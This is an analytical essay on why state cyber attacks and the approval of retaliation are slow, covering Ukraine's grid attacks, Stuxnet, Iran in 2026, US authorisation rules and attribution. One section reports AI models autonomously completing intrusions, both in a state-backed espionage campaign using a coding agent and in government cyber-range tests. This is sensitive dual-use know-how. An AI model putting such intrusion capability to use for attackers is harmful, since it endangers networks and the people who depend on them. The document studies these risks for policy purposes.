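| Election commission, May 2014 | 2–3 months | Disabled the commission's computers days before a presidential vote | Within about 20 hours, from backups |
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | Cut electricity to about 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Cut electricity in part of Kyiv | 75 minutes |
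| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data across Ukraine and spread abroad | Victims could not decrypt the data |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted files at about 200 targets | Reversible |

The first grid attack took 19 months to prepare. In May 2014 Sandworm emailed employees of Ukrainian power companies a malicious attachment about the country's railways, and somebody opened it. The hackers needed another five months to get from the office computers to the systems that control the equipment, and then another fourteen to learn how to operate it. On 23 December 2015 they entered commands by hand and disconnected about 30 substations, while a flood of calls jammed the companies' phone lines. Ninety minutes later they wiped the affected computers. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

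All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but had not acted on it. Maschmeyer therefore attributes the hackers' success mainly to luck rather than stealth.

For the second attack, Sandworm spent another year writing a program that could in theory damage equipment and cause outages lasting days. But Sandworm had overlooked that the industrial systems reversed the network addresses they received, so the damaging commands never reached their targets, as Maschmeyer recounted in a shorter article for the Modern War Institute. This more ambitious attack caused a shorter outage than the first.

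These cases support the claim that physical sabotage takes long preparation, but they support the exact trade-off less well. The 19 months and the 31 months are both counted from the same emails of May 2014, so the second attack was not a separate effort that took longer. Elapsed time also includes any weeks when the hackers were waiting for orders or working on something else. The evidence indicates that work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, nine months before NotPetya spread out of control. Maschmeyer explains BadRabbit's slower pace by its makers' efforts to control it better than NotPetya, but most of its preparation came before they could have learned from NotPetya's spread.

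The need for slow preparation offers less protection against an attacker who doesn't much mind whom he hits, because he can skip much of the work. NotPetya was fairly quick to build and, by Maschmeyer's estimate, reduced Ukraine's economic output that year by about 0.5%, but it spread far beyond what its makers seem to have intended.

Stuxnet was code that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Its makers wanted to damage particular machines while staying hidden. In 2021, Maschmeyer estimated from forensic evidence that it took five years to develop, then gave a range of two to five years in an essay the following year. Even after that much work, its makers did not fully control the code. It spread to computers outside the plant, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010.

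Maschmeyer's later essay, *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (2022), covered the opening months of Russia's full-scale invasion. Sandworm tried to cut off power again, this time by adapting its code from 2016, but defenders discovered the intrusion before it had any effect. Maschmeyer blames the failure on insufficient preparation. Another operation disabled equipment for the Viasat satellite network just as the invasion began. Russia had chosen the date, so its hackers could in principle prepare for it, which a country under surprise attack cannot do.

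### Iran's trouble in 2026

Iran was in roughly that position in 2026, when the United States and Israel began a military campaign against it. Many analysts expected Iran to answer with major cyber attacks. Tuncdogan found that Iranian-linked hackers had little visible effect at first. They later became more active, with influence campaigns, disruptive operations and attacks on exposed infrastructure, but cyber operations never became a major part of Iran's response.

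Tuncdogan considers two other explanations, restraint and a lack of skilled hackers. Iran may have held back against the United States, where the war was unpopular and a lethal attack on civilian infrastructure could have turned opinion in favour of heavier bombing. But restraint can't explain the weak results against Israel, since the two countries were already firing missiles and drones at each other and a cyber attack would hardly have been an escalation. Iran also had experienced hackers. He concludes that Iran lacked access prepared in advance, and had to build it during a war, against defenders who were already looking for intruders.

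The United States and Israel had spent years building access inside Iran. According to reports that Tuncdogan cites only in general terms, they used Iranian cameras and communications networks to locate targets. They gained a real advantage from gathering information and guiding weapons, but that isn't evidence of how quickly they could have sabotaged a power station.

Tuncdogan reaches his conclusion largely by elimination, but he doesn't rule out every alternative. Strong Israeli defences or damage to Iran's own networks could also have produced the weak results. The timing favours his account, though. Hackers who start late should become more effective after some weeks, whereas if Israeli defences were the whole explanation, there would be less reason to expect Iranian activity to grow as the war went on.

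### The objection that the slowness is organisational

In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, Timothy Neslony (2026) accepts Maschmeyer's description of how cyber forces have worked but writes that the trade-off is a product of how the force was built, "not a law of physics". Neslony is a retiring US Air Force officer who began as a hacker and tool developer at the NSA, later commanded units aligned with Cyber Command, and worked on military cyber policy at the White House.

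Neslony describes a Friday afternoon when a group linked to al-Qaeda had seized an American aid worker and was about to move her. Special forces needed her location within 30 minutes. In his experience such requests are typical, and Cyber Command could seldom meet them because it had inherited the NSA's patient way of working, which makes sense for a spy agency that wants to stay inside a network for years.

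When Cyber Command took months to contribute to the campaign against the Islamic State, senior defence officials decided that cyber operations were inherently slow and began planning without them. Commanders also stopped asking for cyber help in emergencies, which reinforced the reputation for slowness.

Neslony also blames the mix of skills. The Cyber Mission Force, which carries out Cyber Command's operations, has about 6,200 people in 135 teams. Most of these people either run existing tools as designed or know particular tools and networks well but can't write new code. If no existing tool fits the target, the operation stalls. Only a few dozen people can build and change tools during an operation, and Neslony says they consistently achieve speed, intensity and control together.

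He would turn their methods into software that ordinary operators could use, including AI agents that handle reconnaissance, check access and select tools. He would start recruits in offence, move the best of them into tool development, and give the hardest job, defence, to the most experienced. He also wants senior officials to delegate authority within limits set in advance. In each emergency, he would have operators start with the access they already have and combine it with the work of soldiers, diplomats or police.

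Neslony's argument explains delays that arise after a unit has useful access but lacks a suitable tool, the right programmer or permission to proceed. A reorganised force could shorten all these delays. The argument does much less to explain why outsiders need months to understand a foreign power company. Neslony accepts that operations like Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid take months or years, and he wants to keep the ability to carry them out. His main example, finding a hostage, involves collecting information without damaging anything, so Maschmeyer could call it a fast, low-intensity operation.

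The Russian cases also count against Neslony's explanation. Sandworm does not share Cyber Command's structure or the NSA's culture, and Western governments regard its parent service as reckless, yet it still took 19 months to cause a six-hour blackout. If American organisation were the main cause of slow preparation, a differently organised and less cautious service should have been much faster.

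Neslony's argument about skill is stronger. Maschmeyer's trade-off holds when all else is equal, including the hackers' skill. A more skilled team might be faster, more destructive and more precise than a less skilled one, even if it would still have to give up some precision to go faster. Neslony gives no timed example of experts achieving all three against a hardened target, perhaps because such operations are secret. But if only a few dozen people have the necessary skill and thousands lack it, software that supplied it could greatly shorten preparation without disproving the trade-off.

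### What AI can speed up

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that AI could accelerate only some parts of an attack. He noted that scanning a network or downloading a file is already very fast, and that AI, which runs on large neural networks, is slow compared with ordinary software. AI is more useful for tactical work that takes people a long time, such as finding flaws and working out how an unfamiliar program works.

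Lohn expects delays in decisions above the tactical level to persist for as long as people want to keep control of whoever or whatever acts for them. Even a superhuman machine would have to find out what ministers, generals and allies want, and they may disagree or may not have said. He thinks fear that a rival will hand such decisions to AI could speed them up more than any improvement in the AI itself.

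He also pointed out that a campaign stays slow if any essential part of it stays slow. In the factory example, suppose each eight-week attempt involves six weeks of work and two weeks of waiting for an employee to make a mistake or for the factory to install something new. If AI does the work ten times faster, an attempt takes 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 weeks, and nine attempts take about 23 weeks instead of 72. Even if the work took no time, the waiting would still take 18 weeks. If better judgement raised the success rate from a third to a half, the team would need only six attempts, which would take about 16 weeks with the tenfold speedup.

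An attacker who doesn't need one particular target can also save time by trying many at once. Suppose AI agents have a 5% chance of breaking into any one utility within a week. If they try 50 utilities and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. As Lohn observes, this suits someone who wants to cause havoc in a region or an industry. It wouldn't have helped the makers of Stuxnet, who needed to reach Natanz.

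Defenders can keep some steps slow. Lohn suggests that systems could hold back large file transfers or mass encryption until a person approves them. An intruder may also have to work slowly to avoid attention, and sending gigabytes of the victim's code to a powerful AI model elsewhere risks detection.

### What AI has already done

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the AI company detected and stopped, and attributes it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news summary of the findings, the agent did 80–90% of the intrusion work, from reconnaissance to gathering data to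 steal.

That percentage measures labour, not time saved. If the remaining tenth included all the waiting, the campaign might have taken nearly as long as it would have without AI. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reported that the hackers got into only a small number of the organisations. They were also spying, so they didn't need to learn how to make a machine fail. The case is good evidence that a state-backed group trusted AI with most of an intrusion in 2025, but much weaker evidence about sabotage.

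Controlled tests have since shown rapid progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tells AI models to attack them. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

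The range was an easy target because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI also tests single skills separately, measuring the length of a task by how long human experts need to complete it. In February it had estimated from these tests that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

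Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated how big an advance Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several cyber benchmarks. Later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, came close to completing the cyber range The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* put freely downloadable models about seven months behind the leaders on these ranges, so any protection from restricting the best models may not last long.

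The newest result removes two of the main reservations about the April test. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a range with stronger security and no attack route planted by the designers. Both OpenAI models broke through without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI tested them without the safeguards that restrict such requests in the public products. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

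AI can now do much of the skilled work of breaking into a protected company network and can move through it on its own, so Neslony's few dozen experts are becoming less of a bottleneck. But 20 hours of expert work on The Last Ones is far less than the 19 months that Sandworm needed for its first blackout. An attacker can start again after failing in a simulation, which also can't reproduce the wait for an engineer to carry a file across an air gap.

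AI may shorten the time attackers spend learning to operate the equipment, which took Sandworm fourteen months, more than it shortens the waiting. Lohn suggests that AI agents could have rare expertise in industrial systems, and an agent that had read the technical manuals might well have caught the reversed addresses in 2016. In that case, AI would improve attackers' control as well as their speed. The evidence is still thin. Completing Cooling Tower shows that a model can attack a simulated plant, but not how reliably it could cause a particular kind of damage in a real one.

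### Faster attacks and the time left to decide

Quicker preparation doesn't necessarily leave the victim's leaders less time to choose a response. If nobody notices the intruders, the victim learns of the attack when the power goes out, whether the preparation took 19 months or 19 days. But quicker preparation does give defenders less time to find the intruders before they attack. Ukraine's power companies missed that chance in 2015. A more alert company would be less likely to catch intruders who needed only a few weeks inside its network.

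If AI shortened preparation, leaders could run out of time to decide before a second attack. In the earlier example, they had 46 days because analysts expected the next attack in 120 days, the investigation took 60 and the reply took 14. If AI let the attacker prepare in 40 days and the other times stayed the same, the window would be 40 − 60 − 14 = −34 days. Leaders would have to decide without a firm attribution, or try to withstand the second attack and respond afterwards.

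AI might speed up the victim's side too. If the investigation took 15 days and the reply took 5, the window would be 40 − 15 − 5 = 20 days. Lohn doesn't know whether AI will make attribution easier. Hackers who use the same models may leave fewer personal traces, but AI could also help investigators combine intercepted messages, technical clues and evidence of motive.

AI matters more to a state that is caught unprepared than to one that has already built its access, as the United States and Israel had in Iran, and so has done most of the slow work. With AI, a country in Iran's position might be able to mount a serious attack within weeks of the first air strike, while the war was still going on and its leaders were angry. Those leaders would also have far less time to call it off than they would in a campaign that takes a year and a half.

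## Who has to approve a cyber attack

Hackers who have broken into a foreign network and built a working tool still need permission to use it. Under the prediction of delegated retaliation, junior officers or software would end up giving that permission because nobody senior could answer in time. That has mostly not happened in the United States, which has by far the fullest public record. Presidents have delegated some authority to the secretary of defense and, in 2026, to two officials who supervise private companies, but no published rule lets software decide to attack.

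Four sets of rules matter here, and the public has seen the text of only two.

| Rules | What the public has | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Policy Directive 20 (2012) | The full text, through a leak | The president, if "significant consequences" are likely; otherwise the agencies, after consulting each other |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (2018) | Officials' descriptions | The secretary of defense, for some urgent operations short of force |
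| Revision of Memorandum 13 (2022) | Press reports | Still the secretary, who must explain any decision to overrule the State Department |
| Memorandum on cybercrime (2026) | The text, without a classified annex | One official each from the Justice Department and Homeland Security, for hacking by private companies |

### What a proposal has to pass

Suppose Russian hackers are attacking American companies through a rented server in Germany, and Cyber Command wants to wipe the server. *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (Ney, 2020), by the Pentagon's general counsel at the time, describes how his lawyers review such a plan. They ask what it would achieve, how the operators would get in and which civilians depend on the server. They then look for authority in the Constitution or a statute, and judge whether the operation would count as a use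 of force, mainly by asking whether a missile strike that did the same damage would count as one. This review keeps the government within the law, although Ney warned that the affected country might see the operation differently.

Planners also have to check for spillover, since the server might hold a clinic's patient records as well as the hackers' tools. Directive 20, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required them to make "all reasonable efforts" to learn who owned the target, where it was and whom the operation could affect.

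If the NSA is reading the hackers' messages on that server, intelligence agencies may also object, because wiping it would cut off the messages and warn the hackers. The FBI may want the server intact as evidence, and the State Department has to consider how Germany would react. Directive 20 required the consent of any country where the government expected effects. It made exceptions for self-defence, for military action the president had approved without that consent, and for cases where the president decided that the need was great enough.

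The president personally had to approve any operation reasonably likely to kill someone, provoke significant retaliation, or seriously damage property, the American economy or foreign relations. If agencies disagreed about policy, the dispute could go from a working group up to the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members.

No public document gives a time limit for any of these steps, so these figures are invented. If the legal review takes 3 days, the target checks 10, the agencies 14, the Germans 21 and the final decision 2, the process takes 50 days when each step waits for the one before it. If the first four steps run at once, it takes 21 + 2 = 23 days. An objection adds the time needed to arrange a meeting of more senior officials.

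Directive 20 exempted defence of one's own network from these approval requirements, so a filter could still block malicious code automatically. The directive, issued some months after Alexander had asked Congress for more pre-authorisation, also contained an emergency clause. If there was no time to ask the president, the secretary of defense could act alone to stop an attack that threatened lives or lasting damage to critical infrastructure. The action had to be nonlethal, no bigger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences, including serious retaliation. The clause therefore let the secretary interrupt an attack but not punish the attacker.

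### Glowing Symphony

The best documented American effects operation is Glowing Symphony, which Cyber Command launched in November 2016 against the Islamic State's propaganda network. A Marine reservist identified only as Neil told NPR that the group distributed its material worldwide through just ten core accounts and servers. Cyber Command planned to break into them and lock the group out.

*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the operation's timeline from declassified orders. Cyber Command created the task force in May 2016, more than a year after the military had ordered cyber support for the campaign. Planners finished a concept for the operation on 12 September. Authorisation came 57 days later, on 8 November, and the order that followed largely copied the September concept. Operators may have used those weeks to get into more accounts,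 so the approval process may not explain the whole delay. In the earlier example of retaliation, leaders had 46 days to choose. At Glowing Symphony's pace they would have missed that deadline by 11 days, although nothing about the attack itself had forced them to hurry.

Some of the servers were in other countries, including allied ones, and policymakers disagreed about how to handle that. Four days before the authorisation, officials agreed a plan for notifying foreign governments, which lists contacts in Israel and the Netherlands. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* reported that the Justice Department, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA all took part in the coordination within the US government. Vetting targets was "lengthy and difficult", according to a briefing. The Defense Post reported that the task force had to put targets through a second round of checks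 after the regional military command had approved them.

Objections did change the operation. Cyber Command's review of the first 30 days found that the time needed to resolve other agencies' formal objections had prevented it from doing something (the details are redacted) "as originally designed". Ash Carter, the secretary of defense at the time, later complained that whenever Cyber Command produced something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay or try to block it, saying it would interfere with their collection. He was also disappointed in Cyber Command itself, which he thought had never produced effective weapons against the group.

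Some of the delay came from inexperience. Martelle told reporters, in an article that SDQuebec (2020) reposted, that Cyber Command had barely operated before and was trying out procedures it had developed in theory. In an after-action briefing, U.S. Cyber Command described the process for avoiding clashes with other agencies as "too immature to execute" and said staff had already made the recommended fix. Defense News (2020) reported that the operation had strained the coordination process but also matured it. A second operation of the same kind would probably have gone faster under the same rules.

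U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony* judged that the forces had carried out the first phase as planned. By day 120 the command was less satisfied and thought it could do only so much against the Islamic State without "significant policy changes," according to a press report held by the National Security Archive, a private research group that obtained many of these documents. Martelle points out that English-language activity by the group's supporters on Twitter fell sharply after November 2016 and did not recover. The drop is consistent with a successful operation, but the battle for Mosul was under way at the same time, and a group that is losing its cities may well post less anyway.

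### The delegation of 2018

President Trump replaced Directive 20 with Memorandum 13 in August 2018. The government has kept the memorandum's text secret. MeriTalk reported that even Congress went more than a year without seeing it, and MuckRock's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 13*, a log of freedom-of-information requests, lists rejections from the FBI and the NSA.

Most of what outsiders know comes from a few sentences by officials. Ney described the memorandum as allowing "the delegation of well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* (Chesney, 2020) notes that officials had already described the delegation as covering actions below the use of force, or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. Chesney thought the word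 "time-sensitive" might narrow the delegation further, but outsiders don't know how strictly the Pentagon interprets the word. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) quotes a member of the Joint Staff as saying that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level".

The first well-known operation after the change came within three months. The American press reported in 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online to influence American politics, on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections. Trump later confirmed in an interview that he had launched the attack.

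Ney explained why lawyers find such a case hard, though he did not name this operation. Americans have a constitutional right to receive information, including from abroad, so the lawyers ask whether the operation is aimed at covert foreign actors or at what they are saying, and whether the military might appear to be taking sides in an election. Chesney thought these questions may well have come up when lawyers vetted the 2018 operation. Cyber Command also knew the election date years in advance, so it could do the slow work beforehand. The case is good evidence that the approval system could meet a deadline, but weak evidence that the power to retaliate had been delegated, since the president said the decision was his.

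There is no public sign that the wider delegation led to automatic attacks. The power to approve moved from one group of people to another, and Ney's lawyers kept reviewing proposals. But the Pentagon wants to automate more. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told Congress in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* that AI would let the force automate "cyber activities in lower risk areas", but she gave no examples and did not mention approvals.

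It is harder to establish whether the change led to escalation. Borghard and Lonergan argued in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* (2018) that it probably would not, partly because attributing an attack and gaining access to a target both take time. They thought even a cyber attack on a power grid would create less pressure to escalate than bombs would. They wanted standing rules of engagement for Cyber Command to reduce the remaining risk, and conceded that a weaker adversary might respond by means other than cyber attacks or conventional war.

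Nobody has publicly identified an operation under Memorandum 13 that set off a wider conflict. But outsiders don't know how many operations the Pentagon has approved or rejected under it, or how many went wrong. A foreign government that retaliated quietly would have little reason to announce it, and Washington might not disclose it either. The lack of a known case is enough to rule out a large public disaster caused by delegation, but not to show that delegation has been safe.

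### The nuclear precedent

American presidents had previously delegated a far more dangerous decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, and Kenneth Geers, a cyber threat analyst, compared nuclear and cyber delegation in a chapter of *Cyber Analogies* (2014), a collection prepared for Cyber Command and edited by Goldman and Arquilla. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from him. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority from his presidency to Gerald Ford's.

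Feaver and Geers describe three conflicting demands: the weapons must always be available, even after a surprise attack; nobody may use them by accident or without authority; and civilians must stay in control. Pre-delegation helps meet the first demand but somewhat weakens the other two. A commander who is to act after Washington has been destroyed must hold everything he needs to issue a valid order, so he could also issue an invalid one, and his subordinates could not tell the difference.

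An order written in advance may also be wrong for the war that actually happens. Until 1968, standing US instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in certain circumstances, particularly if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions so that commanders could strike only the country responsible and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

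The case for similar delegation in cyberspace rests on speed, surprise and the need for specialists. Feaver and Geers thought that some attacks would be too fast even for a pre-authorised officer, so only "automated authority to respond" would help. But they saw two big differences from missile attacks. The victim of a cyber attack may not know where it came from, as the victim of a missile attack did. Cyber attacks also did not threaten to destroy the country, so there was less reason to accept the risks of delegation.

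They concluded that pre-delegation made most sense for defence, since blocking traffic doesn't require knowing who sent it. They would consider letting Cyber Command stop a hostile program on a foreign computer, while leaving the computer's other functions alone, if the attack on critical infrastructure was grave and foreign police wouldn't help or couldn't help in time. They thought any significant retaliation should wait until the attacker had been identified. These limits would reduce but not remove the danger that Snowden saw in MonsterMind.

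Eisenhower delegated because an attack might leave nobody able to reach him. In 2018 officials could reach the White House, but they wanted to spare it and its committees from handling lower-stakes cases one by one. Memorandum 13 therefore suggests that presidents could delegate some decisions because a mistake would do relatively little harm. It is poor evidence that they had run out of time to decide.

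### "Speed bumps"

In March 2022, CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities* reported that the White House had opened a review of Memorandum 13. The main dispute concerned cases like the German server. The State Department wanted more say over whether to warn a country before American hackers acted inside it. Two months later, CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* cited two unnamed people as saying that the departments had reached an agreement, which the president had not yet signed. According to a Washington Post story that Lin summarised, the Pentagon had been able to override the State Department's objection without giving a reason or telling the White House, but would now have to keep both informed of its reasons.

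Representative Mike Gallagher objected that enemy operations moved at "extraordinary speed" and that no one could seriously believe "more speed bumps help" (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022). Fast attacks justify fast blocking, but blocking had never needed the State Department's agreement. Whether it matters to wait another week before wiping a foreign server depends on the case.

Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, argued more convincingly to CyberScoop that authority isn't really delegated if officials must return to the White House for each operation. He had no general objection to notifying other countries. The events of 2016 support him, since objections from other agencies delayed parts of Glowing Symphony. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, recalled the old process as "frozen solid", and Neslony likewise called for delegating authority within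 set limits. A long review also gives the target more time to patch the flaw that the attack relies on.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, thought the Pentagon gave too little weight to how other countries might react. A country may regard an operation on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty, and others can claim the right to do whatever the United States does. He wanted higher-ranking officials to review operations as the diplomatic risk or likely damage increased. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that allies, especially France, already resented American operations that seemed to have no clear limits.

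Neither side had much public evidence. Mark Montgomery, who had helped write the 2018 legislation on cyber operations, said that nobody would know the change had gone too far until an operation failed. Delegation, likewise, may look fine until an operation damages something in an allied country. An error that a reviewer prevents also leaves almost no trace. The closest example in the released files is a heavily censored passage about Glowing Symphony, which indicates that operators may have come close to affecting critical infrastructure or exposing a hacking tool. Cyber Command's staff concluded that it would be "ill-advised" to take such risks unnecessarily in later operations. That is a reason for careful review, but Cyber Command reached this conclusion itself, and it doesn't show that five other agencies needed to be involved.

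Lin's answer seems the most sensible. He would require the president's approval for any operation that could affect an enemy's control of its nuclear weapons, but not for operations whose effects are barely noticeable. He also wanted the government to publish more about which operations need that approval. Several years later, it still hasn't published Memorandum 13. Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, a summary of a Nextgov report, mentions plans to revise the memorandum again.

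Other countries have disclosed much less. Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agency GCHQ, has described a system of ministerial approval and outside oversight. France's public doctrine of 2019 places offensive military operations under the authority of the president and the command of the armed forces' chief of staff. Both descriptions are consistent with senior people keeping control, but neither government has released dated orders like those from Glowing Symphony, so outsiders can't tell how long approval takes. Russia, China and Iran have released nothing comparable. The evidence that approval chains slow cyber attacks therefore comes mostly from the United States, and an adversary with less legal review may well move faster.

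### Private companies

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted American companies may propose operations to spy on such groups or disrupt their systems. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposal, and a company needs written approval before it acts. The law firm Wiley stressed in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) that this isn't "hack back", in which a victim breaks into its attacker's computers on its own initiative.

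The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force. This list is much shorter than Directive 20's, which also required the president's approval for operations likely to seriously harm foreign relations or the American economy. The classified annex may restore some of the dropped requirements. The directors must still consult the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies.

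The directors must also assume that a criminal group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This saves time, because investigators don't have to prove that the group has no government ties. But some governments work closely with criminal hackers, so a company that disrupts what it thinks is a fraud ring could be attacking a foreign intelligence service's contractors.

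CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026) quoted Jason Kitka, a former Cyber Command official, who called the scheme "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats". A former White House cyber official from Trump's first term welcomed it. Kitka has a point about incentives, because the companies may sign commercial agreements with the businesses and agencies that bring them threats, and then propose the operations themselves. But a company that breaks its contract with the government may forfeit a bond of at least $1 million, and one that strays beyond its approved target must stop at once and report it.

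The memorandum also tells officials to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate. It keeps a person in the loop for each operation, but how closely that person can review it depends on the number of proposals. If companies submit 100 a week and each director spends 40 hours reading them, each proposal gets 24 minutes. If AI helps the companies write 1,000 a week, each gets 2.4 minutes.

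## Why victims could take weeks to respond

A government can tolerate slow approvals only if delay does it little harm. Those who predicted that leaders would have minutes to respond assumed that any delay would badly hurt the victim. In five prominent cases since 2014, governments took between five weeks and nine months to respond publicly, and it is easy to argue that the delay did serious harm in only one.

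### Libicki's case for waiting

Martin Libicki had explained why this might happen in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a study that RAND carried out for the US Air Force. His argument depends on four premises:

- The victim can still hit back later, because cyber attacks usually confuse or interrupt systems for a while and seldom break them.
- Hitting back fast doesn't prevent the next attack. Hackers need only a computer and a network connection, so a victim that destroys the attacking machine costs them a few hundred dollars.
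- Hitting the wrong country makes a new enemy.
- Investigators learn more as time passes.

Libicki wrote that if the victim can't disarm the attacker, "there is little point to rushing into retaliation". The victim's main task is then to persuade the attacker not to try again, which takes time.

Nuclear planners had stronger reasons to hurry than victims of cyberattacks. As late as the 1970s, some American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy the country's land-based missiles before they were launched. A fast reply might also have destroyed Soviet missiles still in their silos, whereas a fast reply to a cyberattack can't deprive hackers of the computers they need to attack again.

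Libicki therefore distrusted automatic counter-attack. He warned, as Snowden later did, that an attacker could disguise where an attack came from. He added that the attacker could set up a decoy machine to record and study whatever the victim fired back.

Libicki thought delay weakened deterrence, writing that "deterrence delayed is nearly tantamount to deterrence denied". An attacker can't tell a government that is investigating from one that has no intention of responding. After several years, the attacking country may also have a new government or better relations with the victim, and a penalty may look like an excuse. The argument for waiting therefore supports taking weeks much better than taking years. It is also an argument about safety, since the victim survives the wait even if its threats become less believable.

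His first premise is weaker today in one respect. Libicki thought that a country with all its computer networks shut down would still have an economy about as modern as America's in 1960. Many companies have since got rid of the paper records and staff that would make this possible. But even the victims of NotPetya recovered, and no cyber attack has come close to destroying a major country's ability to retaliate.

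### From a line of code to an accusation

On 24 November 2014, employees of Sony Pictures found a threatening message on their screens. Hackers had stolen emails and unreleased films and were wiping the company's computers. They later demanded that Sony cancel *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

Investigators first examine the intruders' methods and malware, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide for American legislators. At Sony, the FBI found lines of code and deletion methods that matched malware it had already linked to North Korea. Investigators then trace the servers the hackers used. The FBI found that internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the Sony malware.

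Next, investigators add evidence of motive, intelligence reports and the work of private security companies. The film gave North Korea an obvious motive, and the New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Finally, investigators test rival explanations, such as an embittered former employee, and state how confident they are. In American practice, high confidence means they see no reasonable doubt and no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to somebody but has large gaps.

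Each step in tracing an attack to a government adds doubt. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argued that technical questions, such as how the intruder got in, often have firm answers, while questions about motive and responsibility require more judgement. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, noted that naming the party ultimately responsible raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones.

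Suppose that after a week analysts are 95% sure which group carried out an attack. If it was that group, they are 90% sure that it works for a foreign intelligence service, and if it does, they are 80% sure that the government ordered the attack. The chance that the whole accusation is right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. If two more months of work raised the three figures to 99%, 97% and 90%, the chance would be about 86%.

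Suppose that retaliating against a government that did not order the attack would do 100 points of harm. Waiting lowers the chance of that mistake from about 32% to 14%, so it prevents 18 points of expected harm. Leaders should wait if the delay would do less harm than that, as it probably would when the target is a film studio's emails. But if waiting carried a 5% chance of losing a nuclear deterrent, a loss of 1,000 points, the delay would add 50 points of expected harm and they should hurry. The numbers are invented, but comparing the harm from delay with the harm it prevents is the core of Libicki's argument.

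Leaders may also be unsure what the attacker was trying to do. As Rid and Buchanan pointed out, a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at a much larger one, or an accident by someone who was only looking around. Each would call for a different response.

Once the analysts have finished, politicians must decide whether to name a culprit. Doing so can reveal how the government found out and end an operation that investigators were watching. When the security company Kaspersky published a report on a spying campaign called Careto in 2014, the hackers dismantled the campaign within an hour. After the company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the unit stopped its activity for 41 days. These cases also support going public, since exposure disrupted the spies without retaliation.

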